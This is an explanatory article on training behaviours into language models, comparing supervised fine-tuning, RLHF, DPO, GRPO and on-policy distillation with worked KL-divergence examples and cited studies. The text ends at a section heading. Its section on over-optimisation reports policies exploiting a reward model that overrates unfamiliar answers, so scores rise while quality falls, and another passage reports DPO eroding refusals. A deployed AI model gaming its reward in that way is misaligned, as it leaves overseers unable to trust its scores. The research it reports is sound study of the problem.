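# Training language models to adopt a target behaviour: on-policy distillation compared with reinforcement learning, preference optimisation and fine-tuning on examples

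## What it means to train a behaviour into a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers build one in two broad stages. Pre-training fits the network to a very large body of text, after which it can continue almost any document. Post-training then adjusts the network so that it answers questions, follows instructions, keeps to a certain tone or declines certain requests.

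Developers can make that adjustment in four main ways: rewarding good answers, training on comparisons between answers, training on examples of good answers, or having a second model score the learner's own answers piece by piece. The last method, on-policy distillation, spread quickly in 2025 and 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a regularly updated textbook on post-training, Lambert (2025) names Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 among the models whose developers used the method to merge nine or more specialist models into one, though laboratories disagree about the technique.

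### How a model writes, and where a behaviour sits

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the network reads the prefix, which is the prompt plus the answer so far, and computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again, until it draws a marker that ends the answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature near zero, the software almost always draws the most probable token.

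Reinforcement learning has a word for a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The word is policy, and it fits a language model well, with prefixes as the situations and tokens as the actions. If π is the policy, x the prompt and y an answer of T tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here y with the subscript "<t" stands for the tokens before position t. Because the probabilities multiply, small shifts at each token compound into large shifts in what the model writes. If training raises the probability of every token in a 100-token answer from 0.90 to 0.95, the whole answer becomes about 220 times as likely.

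Lambert gives an example of what post-training changes. Two models receive the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only pre-training, names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had post-training, also begins with George W. Bush, but then gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The opening words are identical, so the difference must lie in the probabilities at later prefixes, including the probability of stopping once the question is answered.

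A behaviour here is a pattern in a model's token probabilities over many prefixes. Training one seldom means making a particular word more or less likely everywhere. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers. The same false sentence should therefore be likely after "many people believe that" and unlikely after a plain factual question.

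Suppose a developer wants an assistant to admit when it does not know something. Training has to make the admission more likely after questions the model would get wrong, while keeping it unlikely after questions the model would get right. It also has to make the admission more likely in the middle of an answer, where the model may already have written a confident but false sentence. Any training set contains at most a tiny fraction of the possible questions and partial answers, so the developer depends on the change generalising to the rest.

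### The parts of a training run

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers by raising the probability of the example's token at each position. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded answers more likely, where a reward is a number that a person, a program or another model assigns to an answer. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from a model during training.

In distillation, a model called the student is trained to match the token probabilities of a model called the teacher. The teacher is often larger than the student, but it can be the same size, or a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt.

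Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked one answer as better. Its best-known form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues. The training objectives of both DPO and the usual forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback include a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training began. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a learned reward is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted to, and without the penalty the model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

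### Measuring the gap between student and teacher

Distillation needs a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which comes in two directions. At a given prefix, write T(v) for the teacher's probability of token v and S(v) for the student's:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_{v} T(v)\,\log\frac{T(v)}{S(v)}$$

$$\text{reverse KL} = \sum_{v} S(v)\,\log\frac{S(v)}{T(v)}$$

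Forward and reverse KL both average the logarithm of a ratio of the two models' probabilities over the vocabulary. Forward KL weights the average by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL by the student's. The result is in nats when the logarithm is natural.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4.

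| Token | Teacher | Student | Contribution to forward KL | Contribution to reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.236 | −0.168 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.139 | −0.069 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.139 | +0.555 |
| Total (from unrounded terms) | | | 0.236 | 0.317 |

Single terms can be negative, but the total never is. In the forward column, the terms for B and C cancel exactly, so the total equals the term for A, the teacher's most probable token, to which the student gives too little probability. In the reverse column, only the term for C is positive. The student gives C a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives it 0.1, and this excess dominates because the average weights C by the student's probability.

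The difference is clearer with more extreme probabilities. If the student's probability for B fell from 0.1 to 0.001 while the teacher's stayed at 0.2, B's contribution to forward KL would rise from 0.139 to about 1.06. Its contribution to reverse KL would be close to zero, because the student would hardly ever choose B. If instead the teacher's probability for C were 0.001 and the student's were still 0.4, C would contribute about 2.4 to reverse KL and almost nothing to forward KL.

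Researchers call forward KL mode-covering (a mode is a peak in a distribution) because it becomes very large when the student gives too little probability to anything the teacher might write. They call reverse KL mode-seeking because it becomes large when the student writes what the teacher would not, but increases little when the student leaves out some of the teacher's alternatives. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a teacher distribution that has two separate humps and a student that can form only one. Minimising forward KL stretches the student's hump across both, putting probability in the gap where the teacher has little. Minimising reverse KL places the student's hump over one of the teacher's and leaves the other uncovered.

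The labels do not always predict how the student will behave. Both divergences are zero when student and teacher agree, and *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that near that point they also pull the student in almost the same direction. The choice between them matters when the student starts far from the teacher or cannot copy it. A student could match the teacher's probabilities at any single prefix, but one set of weights has to serve an enormous number of prefixes. In the paper's simulations of a very simple language model, reverse KL usually left the student's probabilities more concentrated than the teacher's, as the label suggests. But when there were too many prefixes, or the teacher spread its probability too widely, reverse KL made the student's probabilities more spread out than the teacher's. This reversal did not appear on average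 in the paper's experiments with real language models.

Forward KL also connects distillation to SFT. The SFT loss is the average of −log S(v) over the tokens in the examples. If the examples come from the teacher, this average equals the teacher's uncertainty plus the forward KL. Lambert derives this in *Lecture 7*. With the three tokens above, the loss is 1.04 nats, of which 0.80 is the teacher's uncertainty and 0.24 is the forward KL. Training can reduce only the forward KL, so SFT on a teacher's answers minimises it, even though the developer never sees the teacher's probabilities.

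### Whose text, and how much information about each token

Names such as "SFT" and "reinforcement learning" each combine two choices that a developer can make separately. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) calls these the source of the states, meaning the prefixes at which the model is trained, and the source of the signal.

Training is on-policy when the current student wrote the text and off-policy when the text came from anywhere else. Off-policy text covers prefixes that the student may seldom reach and leaves out those that follow the student's own mistakes, so one error can lead to more (compounding error). *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, where a novice sees excellent moves but in positions that a novice's games rarely produce.

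The signal can be scalar or dense. A scalar judgement is a single number, or a verdict of better or worse, for a whole answer, while a dense signal gives a score or target for every token. In the chess comparison, a scalar judgement is the result of the game, and a dense signal is a coach's grade for every move. If a student writes a wrong solution of 500 tokens, a scalar judgement lowers the probability of the whole solution and doesn't show where the error is. According to Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning supplies a roughly fixed number of bits of information per rollout, while distillation supplies more bits for longer rollouts.

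Dense signals also differ in how much information they give about the possible tokens at each position. An example answer marks one token as right and gives no information about the others. The teacher's probability for the token the student chose shows how suitable that token was, but not which token would have been better. The teacher's full set of probabilities shows how suitable every possible token was.

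| | Scalar judgement on the whole answer | Dense signal on every token |
|---|---|---|
| **Off-policy: another source wrote the text** | Offline preference optimisation, such as DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs | SFT on example answers; distillation on the teacher's answers |
| **On-policy: the current student wrote the text** | Reinforcement learning with one reward per rollout | On-policy distillation |

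DPO's place in the table depends on a strict reading of "on-policy". In the standard recipe, the developer samples both answers from the reference model, has people compare them, and then trains on the stored pairs. The reference model is the student before training, so the answers become less representative of what the student would write as it changes. Lambert notes that writers on preference training often still call such data on-policy, so two papers that use the term may mean different things. Distillation appears in both rows because using a teacher determines how the targets are made, but not whose text they apply to (*Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2026).

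The developer also chooses the direction of the KL divergence. Papers often pair on-policy text with reverse KL and off-policy text with forward KL. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) attribute this pairing partly to how each divergence is estimated. Reverse KL is an average over the student's choices, so tokens sampled from the student give an unbiased estimate of it, while forward KL needs tokens sampled from the teacher. This reason no longer applies when the developer can read the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, one of the papers that introduced the method, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) treated the share of student-written text and the divergence as independent settings, and used forward KL on student text in several experiments.

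Piskorz and colleagues distilled teachers of 8 billion parameters into students of 1 billion on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. They tested every combination of text source, KL direction and learning rate (the size of each training step). The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's, so the source of the text made little difference to final accuracy on these tasks, though student-written text did help on harder versions of the arithmetic task. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% in every combination, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

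Nie uses a smaller experiment to argue that the source of the text matters. Nie trained a model of 0.6 billion parameters so aggressively on example solutions that its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 44.8% to 42.0%. A student that learned from this damaged teacher at prefixes the student had written reached 46.6%. However, Nie's main comparison includes no student that learned from the damaged teacher's own answers, so it cannot show that the source of the prefixes caused the improvement. The training signal also mattered a great deal. The successful run used short continuations that the teacher wrote from the student's prefixes, while a run that matched only next-token probabilities collapsed to 4.0%.

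### The choice in practice

A developer who wants to train a target behaviour into a model must work out which training signal is available and whose text to apply it to. These decisions constrain each other. A written example comes with its own text, so it offers no guidance when the student has produced a prefix that isn't in the example. A judge can assess any finished answer, whoever wrote it, and a teacher can supply next-token probabilities at any prefix.

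For the assistant that should admit ignorance, a developer with a few thousand well-written examples can use SFT straight away. If people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, preference optimisation suits the data they can produce. A program that checks answers against known facts can supply rewards for reinforcement learning, but the developer then has to decide how to score an honest "I don't know" relative to a lucky guess.

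On-policy distillation requires a teacher that already behaves in the desired way, even when continuing the student's flawed text. The developer also needs access to the teacher's token probabilities, and Lambert points out that the usual token-by-token comparison works only if both models divide text into the same tokens. That favours teachers from the student's own model family. If no such teacher exists, the developer may be able to make one by giving a copy of the student a written instruction to admit ignorance.

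On-policy methods also add the expense of generating new text from the student throughout training, whereas a developer can store off-policy text and reuse it.

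## Reinforcement learning and preference optimisation from scalar judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons between answers to train a language model. The developer first fits a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Both methods derive from the same formula for the ideal trained model, and this formula helps to explain how they go wrong.

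### From comparisons to a reward

The developer samples two answers to each prompt, usually from a model that has already had SFT, and asks a person or another AI model which is better. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more, and an AI comparison less than a cent. He repeats a rule of thumb that human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgements are consistent but carry the judge's biases into the whole dataset.

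A reward model reads a prompt x and a complete answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). Developers often build it from a copy of the language model, replacing the final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, the model gives the probability of that preference as:

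$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one three points ahead wins 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is logistic regression. The win probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

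The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one ranking fits all the comparisons. Pooled judgements from different people can violate this assumption, because the group may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce such a cycle.

In the second stage, the developer trains the policy π to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

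The coefficient β is the penalty, in units of reward, for each nat of KL divergence between the current policy and the reference model. The divergence compares the probabilities that the two models assign to whole answers, averaged over answers sampled from the current policy.

### Turning a reward into an update

The reward arrives after the model has drawn a series of discrete tokens at random, so the developer cannot trace its gradient back through the text. Reinforcement learning works from samples instead. The model writes answers, and training changes the log-probability of every token in an answer in proportion to the answer's advantage, A, which measures how much better it scored than expected:

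$$\text{update} \;\propto\; A(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Early RLHF systems mostly used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the expected reward and limits how far the policy moves in one update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

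$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight solutions are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

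Rewards like these need no reward model, because a program can compare the solution with a known answer or run code against test cases. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It removes the errors of a learned judge, but the developer still has to choose the reward values. For the assistant that should admit when it does not know something, if a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and an admission earn 0, guessing never scores lower than admitting ignorance, so training will discourage admissions. If a wrong answer earns −1 instead, guessing has a positive expected reward only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. At −3, the threshold rises to 75%.

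### The distribution that the penalty defines

The objective with the KL penalty has an exact solution. Writing out the KL term gives:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big]$$

Now define a target distribution that multiplies each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β:

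$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The last two terms in the bracket equal −log π* − log Z, so the objective becomes:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The second term does not depend on the policy. The first is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*. Maximising reward with a KL penalty is therefore the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to π*. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out this derivation. The exponential form is known in physics as the Boltzmann distribution and is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through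 control theory and credits Korbak and colleagues (2022) with stating the reverse-KL equivalence clearly. On-policy distillation is a special case of the same objective.

If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards are 1 and 0, the target probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at β = 0.5, and almost exactly 1 and 0 at β = 0.1. The table extends the example to rewarded answers that the reference model rarely writes, with a reward of 0 for all other answers.

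| Reference probability of the rewarded answer | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.5 | Target at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99.995% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.73% | 95.7% |

Answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. If that model wrote one correct proof three times as often as another, the target preserves that ratio. But training does not always reach the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines rewards that only mark answers right or wrong. As β shrinks, the target approaches the reference model with all the wrong answers removed, which a real network may be unable to represent. The paper predicts that training will then drift towards policies that are nearly always right but write only a few of the right answers.

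### From the optimum to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues obtained DPO by running the formula for π* backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the trainable policy in place of π* leaves a loss that contains no reward model:

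$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

For each training pair, DPO uses the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to each of the two answers. The developer can compute the reference model's probabilities in advance. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with smaller changes for pairs where the policy already strongly favours the preferred answer. Because the policy generates no text during training, DPO needs much less compute than RLHF and is much simpler to run.

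In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy under ideal conditions. The reward model must be able to express exactly the same rewards as the policy's probabilities can, optimisation must be perfect, and the network must be able to represent the best policy.

### When the pairs are fixed

Many developers train on preference pairs that other models wrote, so the data is off-policy from the start. *DPO-Shift* (2025) gives the example of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset for which several language models answered each prompt and GPT-4 chose the preferred and rejected answers.

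Fixed pairs weaken the KL penalty, even when the student wrote them. In RLHF, if the policy starts to write strange text, that text appears in the next batch of samples, where both the reward and the penalty apply to it. The DPO loss has terms only for the two stored answers. It depends on how likely one is relative to the other, so it can fall while both become less likely. If β is 0.1 and training halves the probability of the preferred answer while cutting that of the rejected answer to a tenth of its original value, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.616. The lost probability goes to other answers, and the loss doesn't depend on which ones.

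Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on a single prompt whose preferred and rejected answers were each one token long. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell at worst from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They explain that training moves the model along the difference between the vectors that represent the preferred and rejected tokens. When the two words are close in meaning, subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what they share, and the remainder can point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

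Razin and colleagues found the same effect in safety training. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set, marked refusals as better, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so most of the training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. Because the model had written these pairs itself, off-policy data cannot be the only cause.

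Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the problem to how the DPO loss is derived. They prove that the same loss also follows from a different objective, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it, every optimal policy for this objective gives each answer in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability. In their training runs, 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes.

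Displacement does little harm when the probability moves to equally good answers, such as "yes" in place of "Yes". It matters more in mathematics, where few answers are correct. Several studies reviewed in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) found that DPO tends to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning. One remedy is to add an SFT term that keeps the preferred answer's probability high, which largely suppressed the decline in the experiments in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026). Razin and colleagues found that the term also prevented the fall in refusals, but that keeping only the 5% of pairs with the most distinct answers raised the refusal rate further. The evidence for changing the DPO loss is weaker. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 variants beat plain DPO after correction for the number of comparisons.

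### Why judging first can help

Experiments that compare the two approaches usually favour online training, in which the policy keeps generating new answers and a reward model scores them. Swamy and colleagues point out that this is odd, because the reward model learns from the same stored comparisons as DPO. It therefore cannot contain more information about what people prefer than those comparisons do, and sampling from the policy adds none.

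They tested possible explanations by training the open Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. To keep the comparison fair, they used the DPO loss for both offline and online training. The offline models trained on the stored pairs. For the online models, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model fitted to the same stored pairs ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online models' win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the amount of preference data changed. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely improved the result, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make optimisation easier.

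Swamy and colleagues argue that online training works better than offline training when judging is easier than writing. Checking whether a summary contains the main point is simpler than choosing every word of a good one, and a network can learn a simpler function from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning with a simple learned reward model then only has to search among policies that are best according to some simple reward model, whereas offline training searches among all policies. They found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy.

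If the argument is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when writing is as easy as judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, and the advantage shrank to about one point. They then scored summaries by their overlap with a human-written reference. A judge needs the reference to apply that score, and a writer who had it could copy it. Online training gave no improvement in this test.

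These results make the explanation plausible for summarisation, the only kind of task on which the paper tests it directly. The paper also casts doubt on a more familiar explanation, that on-policy training teaches a model to recover from its mistakes, because a language model cannot delete a token it has written. But it can still write a correction, so this objection is weaker for models that reason at length before answering. For the assistant that should admit ignorance, the first explanation favours online training wherever the developer has an answer key, since checking an answer against the key is far easier than knowing when to abstain.

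### Over-optimising the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce whatever answers score highest, including those that the reward model overrates. After a certain point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called reward over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a reward model of 6 billion parameters stand in for people and called its scores the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, fitted smaller reward models to these, and optimised against the smaller models. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed the curve:

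$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The curve rises to a peak and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, the reward models were little better than chance.

Random error explains only part of this. If the reward model's score were the true quality plus independent noise, selecting high-scoring answers would partly select for positive noise, and the gold reward would rise more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions about the noise, the gold reward would never fall. The observed fall therefore requires a more harmful kind of error, such as the reward model badly overrating unfamiliar types of answer.

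The KL penalty helped little in these experiments. It made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would have, but it did not raise the gold reward at any given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by at most about 41%. Increasing K beyond log M brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. The formula fitted their measurements closely, but they tested it by selecting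 and reweighting sampled answers, so it may not describe full reinforcement learning runs as well.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured over-optimisation in newer models. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, using a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, in place of a human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100. When Qwen3-8B graded the stories instead, the expert's scores rose by only 8% of that gain before starting to fall within a few hundred steps. When Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote and graded plans for alignment research, training achieved 39% of the possible gain before the decline.

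To address this, Ye and Benton collected new expert feedback on the policy's current outputs, updated the grader and continued training. When they fine-tuned the grader on the expert's full written assessments, Qwen3-8B recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments than direct training, and all of it with three times fewer. Haiku 4.5 recovered all of it with ten times fewer. A grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores did much worse, and the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

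DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' curve also fits DPO and similar methods. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. After one pass through the data, its summaries beat those of the starting model 51.8% of the time, but this fell to 45.0% after two passes and 34.7% after four. A modified loss that strengthens the penalty on answers whose probability has fallen kept the win rate at about 51% throughout, so the model was hardly better than before training. These runs used a β of only 0.01, which made the ordinary DPO penalty very weak.

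### What one number leaves out

Giving each rollout a single reward penalises the correct tokens in a wrong solution as much as the mistake. Over many rollouts, those tokens also appear in correct solutions, so the updates to them partly cancel while the updates against the mistake accumulate. Training can therefore eventually isolate the mistake, but it needs many samples.

A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10% the average is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08 bits, whether the answer has 50 tokens or 5,000. A preference between two answers also carries at most one bit, even though it covers twice as much text. A finer score can carry more, but a scale from 0 to 100 is still limited to 6.7 bits.

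To measure the effect on training speed, researchers at Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. With the teacher scoring each token, the copy reached the same level in fewer than 10 steps, which the researchers estimated took 50 to 100 times less computation. That estimate excludes the computation used to train the teacher, which learned from scalar rewards alone.

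### Learning without a teacher

Training on scalar judgements does not require a model that already behaves in the desired way. This matters most to the laboratories with the strongest models, because, as Lambert notes, they have no stronger model to distil from. It also matters when the behaviour is new or specific to one developer, as long as a person or a program can recognise it.

Thinking Machines describes reinforcement learning as a search through strategies. The model tries small variations on what it already does, and when one earns a higher reward, training makes it more common. The model can then try variations on the new strategy. Repeating this process many times can produce behaviour that no model, including the starting one, showed reliably before.

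However, reinforcement learning can only reward a behaviour that appears in the sampled answers. For a behaviour that the starting model shows in one answer out of a thousand, the table above gives a target of 95.7% at β = 0.1. But if GRPO samples eight answers per prompt, fewer than 1% of the groups will contain an example of the behaviour, and in all the others the advantages are zero. Common solutions are to sample larger groups, to choose prompts on which the behaviour is more common, or to begin with SFT on a few written examples so that the behaviour is no longer rare when reinforcement learning starts.

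## Training on example answers and how errors accumulate

Developers often use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and for many behaviours they use it alone. Its main weakness is compounding error, because the examples don't include partial answers that contain the model's own mistakes. Theorists proved in 2010 that the resulting error can grow with the square of the answer's length. Work from 2024 shows that it need not grow this fast under certain conditions, which language-model training only partly meets.

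### Where the examples come from

The SFT loss for one example is the negative log-probability of the whole answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

At each position, the gradient pushes up the logit of the example's token with a strength of one minus its current probability, and pushes down every other token's logit with a strength equal to that token's probability. The upward push is 0.05 if the model already gives the example's token a probability of 0.95, and 0.95 if the model gives it 0.05, so updates are largest where the example differs most from what the model would have written. Tokens that would have been just as good also lose probability, and other examples with similar prefixes have to raise it again.

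People can write examples of a behaviour that no existing model shows. But their answers reflect what they know rather than what the model knows. Suppose someone is writing examples for the assistant that should admit ignorance, and they look up the date of an obscure treaty and include it in an answer. If the model never learned that date, the example trains it to state a date confidently when it can only guess.

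Another model, the teacher, can write the answers instead. Song and Zheng call this sequence-level distillation and trace it to a 2016 paper by Kim and Rush. It requires only the teacher's text, so the teacher and student can divide text into different tokens. The teacher can also be the student's own starting model with written principles in its prompt, which is a form of context distillation.

Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the reasoning model QwQ-32B's answers to 400,000 prompts. The trained model scored 60% on AIME'24, a mathematics competition. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, its score rose with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers extrapolated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts, so each doubling of the data would add only about four points. They also cite a 2023 finding by Gudibande and colleagues that a student model can learn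 its teacher's style and confidence without learning to be as factually accurate.

In rejection sampling, the student writes several answers to each prompt, a scorer gives each answer a scalar score, and the developer runs SFT on the best ones. The scores determine which answers enter the training set but do not appear in the loss, which treats all the selected answers alike. The model improves at the task because of this selection, although developers also train on unfiltered samples to limit forgetting.

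If a pass-or-fail scorer selects the answers, they follow the model's own distribution with the failures removed. Reinforcement learning with a binary reward and a very small KL penalty has the same target. SFT approaches this target by minimising forward KL, which heavily penalises dropping any of the correct answers.

In rejection sampling, the first SFT update on the student's correct answers points in the same direction as a simple reinforcement learning update that gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. After that, reinforcement learning keeps scoring fresh answers, while rejection sampling trains on a stored batch that becomes off-policy as the student changes, unless the developer samples a new one. Rejection sampling also discards wrong answers, whereas GRPO trains the student to make them less likely.

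The selected data tends to favour easy prompts. With eight samples per prompt, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 57% chance of producing at least one correct answer, while a model that solves it 1% of the time has an 8% chance. For the assistant that should admit ignorance, a developer could sample ten answers to each question, keep a correct one if most are correct, and keep an admission if every attempted answer is wrong. The examples would then reflect what the student knows, but this only works if some of the student's samples already admit ignorance.

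### How one slip spreads

Exposure bias is the mismatch between the prefixes the student sees in training and those it sees in use. How much harm it does depends on whether the student can recover from a mistake.

Suppose a model that is on course slips with probability 0.001 at each token. The expected number of tokens off course depends on how quickly it recovers:

| Length of answer | Never recovers | Recovers after ten tokens on average | Recovers at once |
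|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 4.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 368 | 9.8 | 1 |
| 10,000 tokens | 9,001 | 99 | 10 |

If ε is the slip rate and T the length, the formula for a model that never recovers is:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big)$$

About 37% of 1,000-token answers contain no slip. If the model never recovers, the rest stay off course from the first slip to the end. Lengthening answers from 100 to 1,000 tokens multiplies the expected number of off-course tokens by 75 without recovery, but only by about ten when the model recovers quickly. At 1,000 tokens, halving the slip rate of the model that never recovers would reduce the expected number from 368 to 213, whereas recovering after ten tokens on average would reduce it to about 10.

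### The bounds from imitation learning

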